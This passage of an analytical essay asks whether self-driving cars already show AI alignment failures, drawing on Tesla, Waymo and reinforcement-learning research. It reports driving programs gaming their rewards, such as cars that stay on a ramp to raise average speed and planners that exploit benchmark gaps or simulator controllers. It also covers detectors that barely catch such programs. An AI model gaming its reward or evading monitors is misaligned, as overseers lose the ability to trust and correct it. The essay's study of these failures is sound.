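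These standards conflict in the cases above. A Tesla that rolled through a stop sign was aligned with Tesla and with an owner who had picked the "Assertive" profile, but not with the law, and a pedestrian at that junction had no say. The developer and the user can also disagree. Earlier versions of FSD let drivers set a maximum speed, but Tesla replaced that setting with the profiles. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has declined to bring the setting back, calling it an "anti-pattern", according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some owners find "Standard" too fast, and they still have to pay any speeding tickets.

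The argument about robotaxis judges alignment by whether a car does what its developer intends. By that standard, the cars were aligned in the rolling-stop, "Mad Max" and double-yellow-line cases, so these cases do not support the view that cars already show the fault alignment researchers fear.

These cases are a problem for premise 1 if "failure" means anything that regulators or the public can reasonably object to. Some failures then come from neither perception nor planning, so the premise is too broad. A supporter can save it by counting only what the developer regards as a failure. But then a good record shows only that the cars drive as their maker wants, which would not reassure someone like Schreiber on the crosswalk.

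Judging a car by its developer's intention also requires outsiders to know what that intention was. The main reason to classify Waymo's school bus behaviour as a priority error and Tesla's rolling stop as a choice is that Waymo disowned the behaviour, while Musk defended the rolling stop even as Tesla removed it. But companies have a motive to describe an unpopular choice as a mistake. Tesla's recall report is unusually good evidence because it sets out the intended behaviour in writing, condition by condition.

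Tesla could also remove the rule easily because it was written down. The company decided to disable rolling stops ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA about them. Tesla's current speed profiles may be harder to correct. According to the manual, the car chooses its speed based on posted limits, surrounding traffic and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles". If that data includes how fast people usually drive on a road, the car could speed where they do without anyone at Tesla having chosen that speed.

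## Driving programs trained by reward in simulation

If Tesla's cars take their speed partly from how other people drive, then some of their behaviour comes from data rather than from anyone's decision. With reinforcement learning, people decide even less of the behaviour directly. Engineers write a reward, a program tries actions in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Because engineers don't specify how the program should drive, a mistake in the reward can lead to driving that nobody wanted.

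The investigators in Tempe and San Francisco reported no sign of such a mistake, and Waymo's recall filings are too brief to reveal one. In published research, however, anyone can compare a reward with the behaviour it produced, and the comparison shows that such mistakes occur in driving too.

### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely. They devised eight checks for flaws in a reward, and anyone can run most of them without training a program. One is a check for missing considerations, such as passenger comfort. Another is a check for rewards based on a style of driving instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 publications used such rewards. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car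 from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

One check compares three trips: the car arrives safely, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked than crashed. The check could be applied to nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecked the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would score about 501 points and a parked car would score 0.

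The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly but still allowed a great many crashes. Isele and colleagues wrote one of them for a car crossing an intersection. It deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a stationary car runs out of time after 20.

| Trip | Deduction for time | Other reward | Total |
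|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays put for 20 seconds | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gets across in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying put then score the same when:

0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every 110 metres would score as well as one that never moved. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better.

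None of the nine rewards required a crash rate as low as the group's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest broke even at about one crash per kilometre, 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. By the same calculation, Isele's group would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 for its reward to break even at the teenager's rate.

Despite these figures, the trained cars wouldn't necessarily crash every hundred metres. Getting across safely still earns the most under the intersection reward, so a more skilful program would crash less. The low penalty matters when the program can't tell whether a gap is big enough, because it then goes where a careful person would wait. The box of floor tiles was the same kind of case, because better perception could hide a bad weight. These were also research projects, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing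 video game.

Engineers can't simply raise the penalty for collisions either. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward function that penalises collisions but gives no positive reward. Programs trained on it learn to stay almost still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the program improves.

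All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car drove acceptably. That may be why the review found no spectacular loopholes, such as a car circling forever to collect points for progress. But this process tests a reward with only one learning method and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the program more opportunity to find loopholes that the tuning missed.

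### The car that stayed on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what happens when a more capable program trains on a flawed reward. One of its test settings was a traffic simulation in which most cars followed a standard model of human driving and a learned program controlled the acceleration of the rest. The program received the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but trained the program on a proxy reward that was wrong in one of three ways.

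- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right considerations but gives one too little importance, such as the penalty for changing lanes. This is a priority error.
- **Ontological:** the proxy measures something different that is meant to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speed near the merge only.

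Rewarding a driving program for average speed can produce different behaviour from rewarding it for short commutes, although the two goals sound similar. When the reward was average speed, small networks let their cars merge from an on-ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. An example with invented numbers shows how this increased the reward. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it waits, the other nine drive at 30, and the average across all ten is 27.

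| | Average speed (metres per second) | Average time for a 3 km trip |
|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 25 | 120 seconds |
| The car waits on the ramp for ten minutes | 27 during the wait | 160 seconds |

The program had the relevant information and did what it was rewarded for. This was a specification error, and more skill made its effects worse, as premise 3 predicts. Similarly, finer control over acceleration in the traffic setting left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score.

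Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards across four settings (traffic, a pandemic, a diabetic patient's insulin and an Atari game). Performance on the true objective got worse under only five of them. Penalising acceleration too lightly did no harm in traffic, so some priority errors are harmless even with a capable learner. The ramp is an extreme case because it was the only setting where the proxy and the true objective tended to move in opposite directions. In others, the program exploited the proxy even though the two usually rose together.

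Four of the five bad outcomes appeared abruptly as the networks grew. That is more worrying for a car company than the stuck cars, which anyone watching the simulation would notice. A developer could test a small version, find that it handled merging well, and have no warning about the larger one. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad programs automatically by comparing their choices with those of a trusted program. In the ramp case, one detector ranked a bad program as more suspicious than a good one only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and the best detector did so 71 per cent of the time.

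### Gaps in current driving scores

Researchers have since moved on to much larger driving programs, but designing the reward has not become routine. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a wide variety of reward terms, reflecting different priorities. Many groups now train their programs on the same scores they use to compare them, so training rewards behavior that exploits any gap in the scoring.

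*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) identifies two such gaps in a score that comes with one of Waymo's public datasets. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The score compares a program's planned path with up to three paths that human raters have marked, but it checks the car's position only 3 and 5 seconds ahead, so a program could wander in between. A program could also learn to match whichever highly rated path was easiest to hit. For training, the group checked the position every second and blended the raters' paths together. Because they closed both gaps in advance, their work shows that developers expect reward hacking in driving, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens.

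Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They compared pairs of published driving programs, one trained by imitation and the other trained further, in most cases by reward, and measured behaviour that the usual score leaves out. The score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In 42 pairs of otherwise similar paths, the wrong-way path went 8.8 metres against the lane's direction on average, and its score differed from the other path's by about 0.00002.

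Reward training raised the score of the smaller version of ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with lane direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967, its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802, and its planned path wobbled more than three times as much. Another program, NoRD, improved on both the score and nearly everything else, perhaps because it started from a lower level. A gap in a reward therefore allows bad driving but doesn't guarantee it. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026), which audits the same family of scores, makes the related point that a scorer is faulty if it gives different behaviours equal marks, even if no program has learned to exploit the fault.

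Zhu and colleagues then changed how the simulator carried out each plan. In one version, a controller steered a simple model of a car along the planned path, which smoothed out sudden movements. In the other, the simulated car followed the plan exactly. Each program made a new plan every half second, based on where the previous plan had taken the car.

| Program | Effect of reward training on the score, with the controller | Effect with exact following |
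|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

When the simulated car followed its plans exactly, Qwen-Drive left the road 111 times after reward training, compared with 26 before. Its plans looked sensible individually. In an earlier set of runs, about 83 per cent of the plans had the car slowing down, but the program kept replacing each plan with a faster one before the car slowed. It did this at every opportunity in 196 of 287 scenes.

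This failure is hard to classify. The program stopped driving competently when the simulator changed, so it doesn't qualify as goal misgeneralisation, which requires a system to stay competent. But the training meant to improve its driving caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the reason. The controller may have masked faults in the plans, so the reward could not discourage them.

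### Copying what drivers do without their reasons

Engineers can avoid writing a reward by using imitation learning, in which a program trains on recordings of human drivers and learns to predict what the driver did at each moment. Nobody has to specify how much delay or discomfort should count, because the drivers' choices already reflect how they weighed them. But the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons for those choices.

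de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two programs that learn to brake. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the program with the dashboard drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on and the light doesn't come on until it brakes. The program with less information has to rely on the pedestrian ahead.

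The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving study set in a realistic video game. A program that also received a record of the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 on average, against 3.38), though the results varied widely.

This remains an active problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a driving program that learns that a stopped car stays stopped, because a stopped car in the recordings is usually still stopped a moment later. Another version of the fault is the "copycat" problem, in which a program repeats its own previous action. KE:SAI released an openly documented driving program in November, and its paper *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) names the copycat problem as one of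 two main challenges the training had to overcome.

Ordinary tests can miss such faults. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a program can score competitively using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that some standard scores hardly change when researchers remove what the car perceives. A program could therefore pass these tests while relying on the wrong cue.

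The brake-light program had the pedestrian in its image, but it mistook an effect of braking for a reason to brake. This is a competence failure. Under Christiano's definition, it resembles mistakenly buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, which is an error of fact rather than of goal. It isn't goal misgeneralisation either, because a car that waits for its own brake light fails to stop and isn't skilfully pursuing any goal.

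A different cue could change the answer. Suppose that in nearly every recording, the driver entered a junction right after the car in front. The program might learn to follow that car, and would follow a reckless driver through a red light while steering perfectly. It would resemble the agent that followed a bad guide through the spheres in the wrong order, and its learned goal would be to follow the car in front.

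Either kind of cue is a problem for premise 2, because more recordings of the same sort may not help. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, programs with a misleading cue needed many more demonstrations to reach the same standard, or never reached it. *Deploying Embodied Model* describes a shortcut in robot control that solves the copying task exactly, so no amount of data removes it. A competence failure can therefore persist because the program already does well at what its training measures, which is the reason premise 3 gives for failures of objective. Instead of adding recordings, engineers can let the program act and learn from the consequences, or ask a human expert what to do in the situations it gets into.

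Rewards can also influence what a program attends to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared driving programs with the same design and training data but different rewards. Their attention to the planned route differed by up to a factor of two, depending on how closely the reward was related to navigation. A car might therefore miss a fact because using it never increased the program's reward in training. Asking whether a trained program had the facts is still useful, but even if it lacked them, the objective may be at fault.

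### How Waymo combines copying and reward

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) reported in *ChauffeurNet* that training a program to copy 30 million examples of human driving did not prepare it for complex situations. They added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from the human's path, and penalized the program for bad outcomes such as collisions.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. The simple reward was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and fell to −1 as the gap closed, with a similar penalty near the edge of the road. The program had to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings.

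| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1 per cent of scenes | Distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from recordings | 5.8% | 98% |
| Copying while driving in simulation | 4.2% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 71% |
| Copying and reward | 2.6% | 88% |

The combination cut failures, defined as collisions or leaving the road, by 38 per cent compared with the better of the two copying methods. The program trained on reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed down inside an intersection, and another car hit it from behind.

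The combined program was safer but made less progress along its routes. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, it got much further with little loss of safety, but a large reward made its driving worse. They had to choose the size of the progress reward themselves, as well as the balance between copying and reward.

They had also left traffic rules out of the reward, hoping the program would learn them from human drivers, and it mostly did. But seven of the 40 failures they examined involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of 40 for copying in simulation. Lu and colleagues attribute a few failures to the missing rules, though the sample is small and some of the combined program's collisions happened because the other vehicles were recordings that couldn't react.

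Waymo's current method is more elaborate. The company says its engineers adapt one large foundation model into three "teacher" models. One drives, one simulates traffic, and one, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The teachers are too large to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so engineers train smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, a process called distillation.

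The driving model also learns by reinforcement in a closed-loop simulation, where the simulated traffic responds to what the car does. A brake-light shortcut would do badly there because the car would fail to brake and hit something. The Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better alternative to each example and adds it to the training data. Each new version must pass simulation tests and a safety review before release.

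Most of these records now come from Waymo's own driverless cars, which have covered far more miles than its human drivers. They include situations that no human driver recorded. They also include the program's own habits, so later versions could learn a bad habit that the Critic doesn't flag.

Much therefore depends on the Critic. Waymo says that without a good one, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". It tunes the Critic to catch problems from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking. But the Critic and the simulator come from the same foundation model as the driver. If that model represents a hazard poorly, the driver may fail to respond to it, the simulator may never produce it and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo then trains the three differently, so they needn't share every weakness, and it also uses feedback from riders and its own experts' judgement.

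The validation layer in the car is a more independent check, because it can block a path whatever score the driving model gave it. Waymo says the layer is also based on AI and uses reinforcement learning among other techniques, so it is not a simple list of rules. A layer that blocks dangerous or illegal paths may do nothing about a car that stays still for a bad reason, as the cars on Pan's ramp did. It can also fail to enforce a rule, either because it lacks the rule or because it doesn't detect that the rule applies. Waymo's cars passed stop arms and drove into coned-off lanes, so if the layer was running at the time, it lacked the relevant rule, failed to detect the situation, or another priority overrode the rule.

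### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo justifies its validation layer by arguing that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network makes its decisions. Rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. He argued that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload and try again. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour the company with the longest record.

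Waymo's rivals say that their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo supports part of their case when it explains that it replaced many small programs with a few large models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what matters. A person who decides in advance which objects a car should detect may leave something out, and an end-to-end network doesn't depend on that person's list.

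The two approaches are more alike than the dispute suggests. Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, so training can use an error in the final path to adjust every earlier stage. But Waymo's model also produces explicit objects, road features and their properties along the way, which the validation layer and the simulator can use. A checker for a pure end-to-end network would have to get that information elsewhere.

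End-to-end driving programs still depend on written objectives, but engineers apply them during training instead of in the car. Li Auto's researchers had to specify what their reward would count. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which presents a simulator for training end-to-end programs, points to a published method whose reward covers safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. Engineers can misjudge the balance between these as easily as the weights in a hand-written planner, and the resulting fault is harder to find and correct in a trained network. Waymo could change the ranking that sent its cars past school buses within weeks of identifying it, whereas changing a ranking spread across a trained network may require new training data, a changed reward and another round of tests.

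### What keeps a wrong goal small

A divergent goal has much less scope to develop in a car than in a general-purpose AI agent. Lu, Fu and colleagues trained on 10-second segments and discounted later rewards so steeply that a collision 50 steps ahead counted for less than 2 per cent of an immediate one. The programs that Zhu and colleagues tested planned 4 seconds ahead. Such training doesn't reward a program for what happens an hour later, so it has no obvious way to teach a car to mislead its engineers today to avoid correction next month.

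The car also has a narrow range of actions. The program in Lu's study could only steer, accelerate and brake. A Waymo car can ask remote staff questions too, but it can't write software or send money. And it drives in public, where passengers, police officers and other drivers notice odd behaviour that the Critic might miss.

A short horizon and a few controls limit what a driving program's wrong goal can be about, but they don't limit how severe a crash can be. The cars on Pan's ramp interfered with the true objective using only their accelerators, and Qwen-Drive left the road within 4 seconds.

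It is difficult to judge from outside how close deployed cars come to the conditions in these experiments. Waymo's public accounts confirm the use of rewards and penalties in simulation, larger models over time, and a trained model that proposes the car's path. They do not include the reward itself, its weights, or how often the validation layer blocks a path. Other developers are no more open. *X-World 1.6* states that it does not present the reward it describes as its developers' in-house configuration. KE:SAI notes that Nvidia has released the finished weights of its Alpamayo 1 driving model but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. Even among academic papers, Knox and colleagues found that only one in ten fully specified its learning problem, and they had to write to the other papers' authors.

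The most informative test would repeat Pan's experiment on a real driving program, training versions of different sizes on the same reward and checking whether any scored higher while driving worse by an independent measure. Only the companies have the means to run it. Waymo may well do something similar already, since it says it uses several evaluation methods before each release. If those tests have caught learned goals that differed from the written ones, engineers would have corrected them in simulation, and no crash report or recall would mention them. Waymo's safety record would then partly reflect success in correcting objectives, contrary to what the competence argument assumes.

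## Waymo's crash record as evidence

Waymo publishes its crash statistics online and updates them every few months. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 crashes rather than about 1,024.

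| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In September, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Nobody can identify those people, because 841 is the expected number of crashes minus the actual number, with each avoided crash counted as one injury.

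The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the average human rate. They were in 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

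### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match how its own rate is calculated. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

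Waymo then weights the human figures by where its cars drive, because people crash more in dense neighbourhoods. The weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where the weighted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

The last step applies only to injury crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of these are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82 per cent with no such correction, so the finding that Waymo crashes less often doesn't depend on the adjustment.

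The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That makes it the right comparison for measuring how Waymo's cars change the risk on today's streets, but a poor one for judging whether they drive as well as a careful person. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. It does cite a study of insurance claims that used newer cars as the benchmark, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars.

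Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. Miller (2026) quotes a report by Impact NYC, which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a "significantly higher rate" of serious and fatal ones. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo's percentages imply only three serious or fatal crashes in all 271 million miles, so one or two cases can greatly change the result of such a comparison.

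### What outsiders have checked

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in three peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo used the same methods for its figures covering 271 million miles, but published those on its website. Anyone can download the crash list and mileage used to calculate them.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, they lowered the robotaxi count instead of raising the human one. They read the reports that robotaxi companies had filed with NHTSA and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed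 78 per cent of the robotaxi crashes.

Waymo's cars were in 64 of the remaining crashes while driverless, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. Their overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, perhaps because the study compared them with human drivers across the whole urban area rather than on the busy streets where Waymo's cars spend most of their time. The study had only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to support any conclusion about them.

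Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash descriptions. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for even this limited check. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Many Waymos drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Philip Koopman, who has criticised Waymo's school bus record, told Zipper that this alone should make a robotaxi look safer than a taxi. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 6 may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 in occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74 per cent instead of 81. Waymo also does better on airbag deployments, which happen whether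 or not anyone is inside, so empty cars can explain only a small part of the difference.

### The dispute over deaths

Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of June 2026. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars stopped at a light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In Tempe, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park, and the collision threw the rider in front of another vehicle. A third death, in Dallas in August, came too late for the latest statistics. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) said a car hit a man, causing him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane. On these accounts, none of the three crashes began with a mistake by the Waymo.

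Researchers disagree about how to interpret such small numbers. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025 by its two deaths. The result, about 64 million miles per death, looked worse than the national average of about 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* pointed out that the two figures aren't comparable, because the national one divides the miles of all vehicles by all deaths, whereas Raifman's counts each death in full against just one of the several vehicles involved. By the article's calculation, human drivers counted Raifman's way are in a fatal crash every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo.

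Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* divides each death among the vehicles involved. Waymo is assigned a third of the motorcyclist's death and a seventh of the death in the seven-car crash, for a total of 0.47. Koopman compares this with 0.63 for human drivers over 100 million miles and calls the two roughly comparable. However, 0.63 is the chance that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in that distance. The expected number of deaths is 1 or a little more, which makes Waymo's figure look better than Koopman's comparison suggests, although that figure is based on two crashes.

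The standard calculation of how many miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average a decade ago. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−r × n). A fleet with no deaths can claim with 95 per cent confidence to be at least as safe as human drivers once it has driven so many miles that a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of having no deaths.

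e^(−r × n) = 0.05

n = 2.996 ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

The figure of 275 million miles is at the lower end of the range in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. Its abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, puts the distance needed at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what one wants to demonstrate. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, rounded the human fatality rate and got 300 million miles. Waymo was then giving 50,000 rides a week, and at that pace it would have needed about 20 years to drive that far. It has since grown so fast that it had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but there were deaths along the way, and each death raises the distance required.

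| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million miles | Miles needed at one per 56 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 168 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 266 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 353 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 434 million |

The last column is the fairer comparison for Waymo because it counts human drivers' fatal crashes the same way as Waymo's. Human drivers would have been in about 4.8 fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo was in two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do that well or better about 14 per cent of the time, so the evidence leans towards Waymo but doesn't reach the usual standard for statistical significance. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. At the human rate, about 22 deaths would occur over that distance, which is enough to estimate a rate rather than only set a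 limit on it.

Waymo accepts that its cars haven't driven enough to draw conclusions from deaths alone. The Argument replies that this hardly matters for policy. When an outcome is very rare, researchers normally study a more common one that correlates with it. Waymo's cars have far fewer injuries, airbag deployments and collisions with pedestrians, so it would be strange if their death rate were higher.

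That argument is convincing for ordinary city crashes. About one in 18 injury crashes among human drivers is serious or fatal, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo, so Waymo's remaining crashes don't seem unusually severe. But the reasoning works only for dangers that cause many small crashes for every big one, because otherwise minor injuries give little warning of deaths. In San Antonio, for example, a robotaxi with nobody aboard was swept into a creek. That added nothing to the injury count, but the same error could have killed a whole family if one had been inside.

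### What the mileage calculation assumes

Each of these calculations treats past miles as a sample of future ones, but most of the past miles were on city streets. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison behind the 82 per cent figure because it has driven too little on them, and California has since barred its cars from freeways. Waymo also notes on its page that none of its cities has much snow, but it is preparing to drive without a human in Denver, which gets a lot of it.

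Waymo's crash record also reflects the work of the remote staff who help its cars. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge a driverless car's safety without knowing how much remote staff contribute to it. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Even so, past miles would be a less reliable guide to future safety if Waymo halved the number of staff per car.

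Software is a harder problem because Waymo keeps changing it. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad release could quickly turn a safe car into a "death machine." Waymo pools the data from all its releases, arguing that smaller samples would be less informative. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that each safety-relevant update must meet before release, and treats crash data as a check afterwards. The release that caused cars to pass stopped school buses presumably met the criteria that applied at the time.

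Comparing two versions of Waymo's page gives a rough test of Koopman's worry. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles in the version for December 2025. Subtracting that version's totals from the June totals leaves the latest 100 million miles, though the difference also includes some earlier driving in Atlanta that Waymo had not previously counted.

| | Through December 2025 | Added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
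| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Crashes with any airbag deployed, per million miles | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Serious or fatal crashes | 3 | 0 |

Human drivers would have had about 20 serious or fatal crashes in the added distance. Waymo reported none, though that count may rise because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had only about two, so a count of zero doesn't prove that its cars became safer. But nothing in the table suggests that any release in those months made them much more dangerous.

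Restarting the mileage count for each software release would matter less than it sounds, at least for injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. Human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 10. A release that drove no better than humans would stand out within a month, although people would get hurt in the meantime. Deaths would take longer to assess, because Waymo would have to run the same software for about a year and a half, without a single death, to reach 275 million miles.

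Using the crash record as evidence also assumes that the cars' failures don't depend on whether anyone is watching, an assumption that road safety researchers seldom need to state. Waymo's cars record everything they do, and the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA. In that sense all 271 million miles were observed, and the record contains no unobserved driving to compare them with. The assumption is very likely true of these cars, but the reasons for believing it come from how they are built rather than from the miles they have driven. They have only a few controls, and their training rewards only the next several seconds of driving.

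### Rare conditions and absent ones

A condition can be rare on the road without being missing from Waymo's record. Suppose some combination of circumstances, such as a mattress falling off a truck at dusk in heavy rain, comes up once per 100 million miles. The chance that it never comes up in Waymo's 270 million miles is e^(−2.7), or about 7 per cent. Waymo's cars have therefore probably met it at least once, and they have met most of the more common combinations many times.

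Now suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software has a fault that causes an obvious crash whenever those circumstances arise. The cars drive a long way without such a crash. If q is the chance of that happening even though the fault is present, the engineer's new estimate should be:

0.1 × q ÷ (0.1 × q + 0.9)

As the miles add up, q shrinks for the mattress, but it stays at 1 for a condition that never comes up on public roads, because the cars would have had a clean record with or without the fault.

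| Miles without such a crash | Estimate if the condition arises once per 100 million miles | Estimate if it never arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 million | 3.9% | 10% |
| 270 million | 0.7% | 10% |
| 1 billion | Under 0.001% | 10% |

The middle column slightly overstates how much clean miles lower the estimate, because it assumes that the fault causes a crash every time. If the fault caused a crash one time in ten, 270 million clean miles would lower the estimate only to 7.8 per cent.

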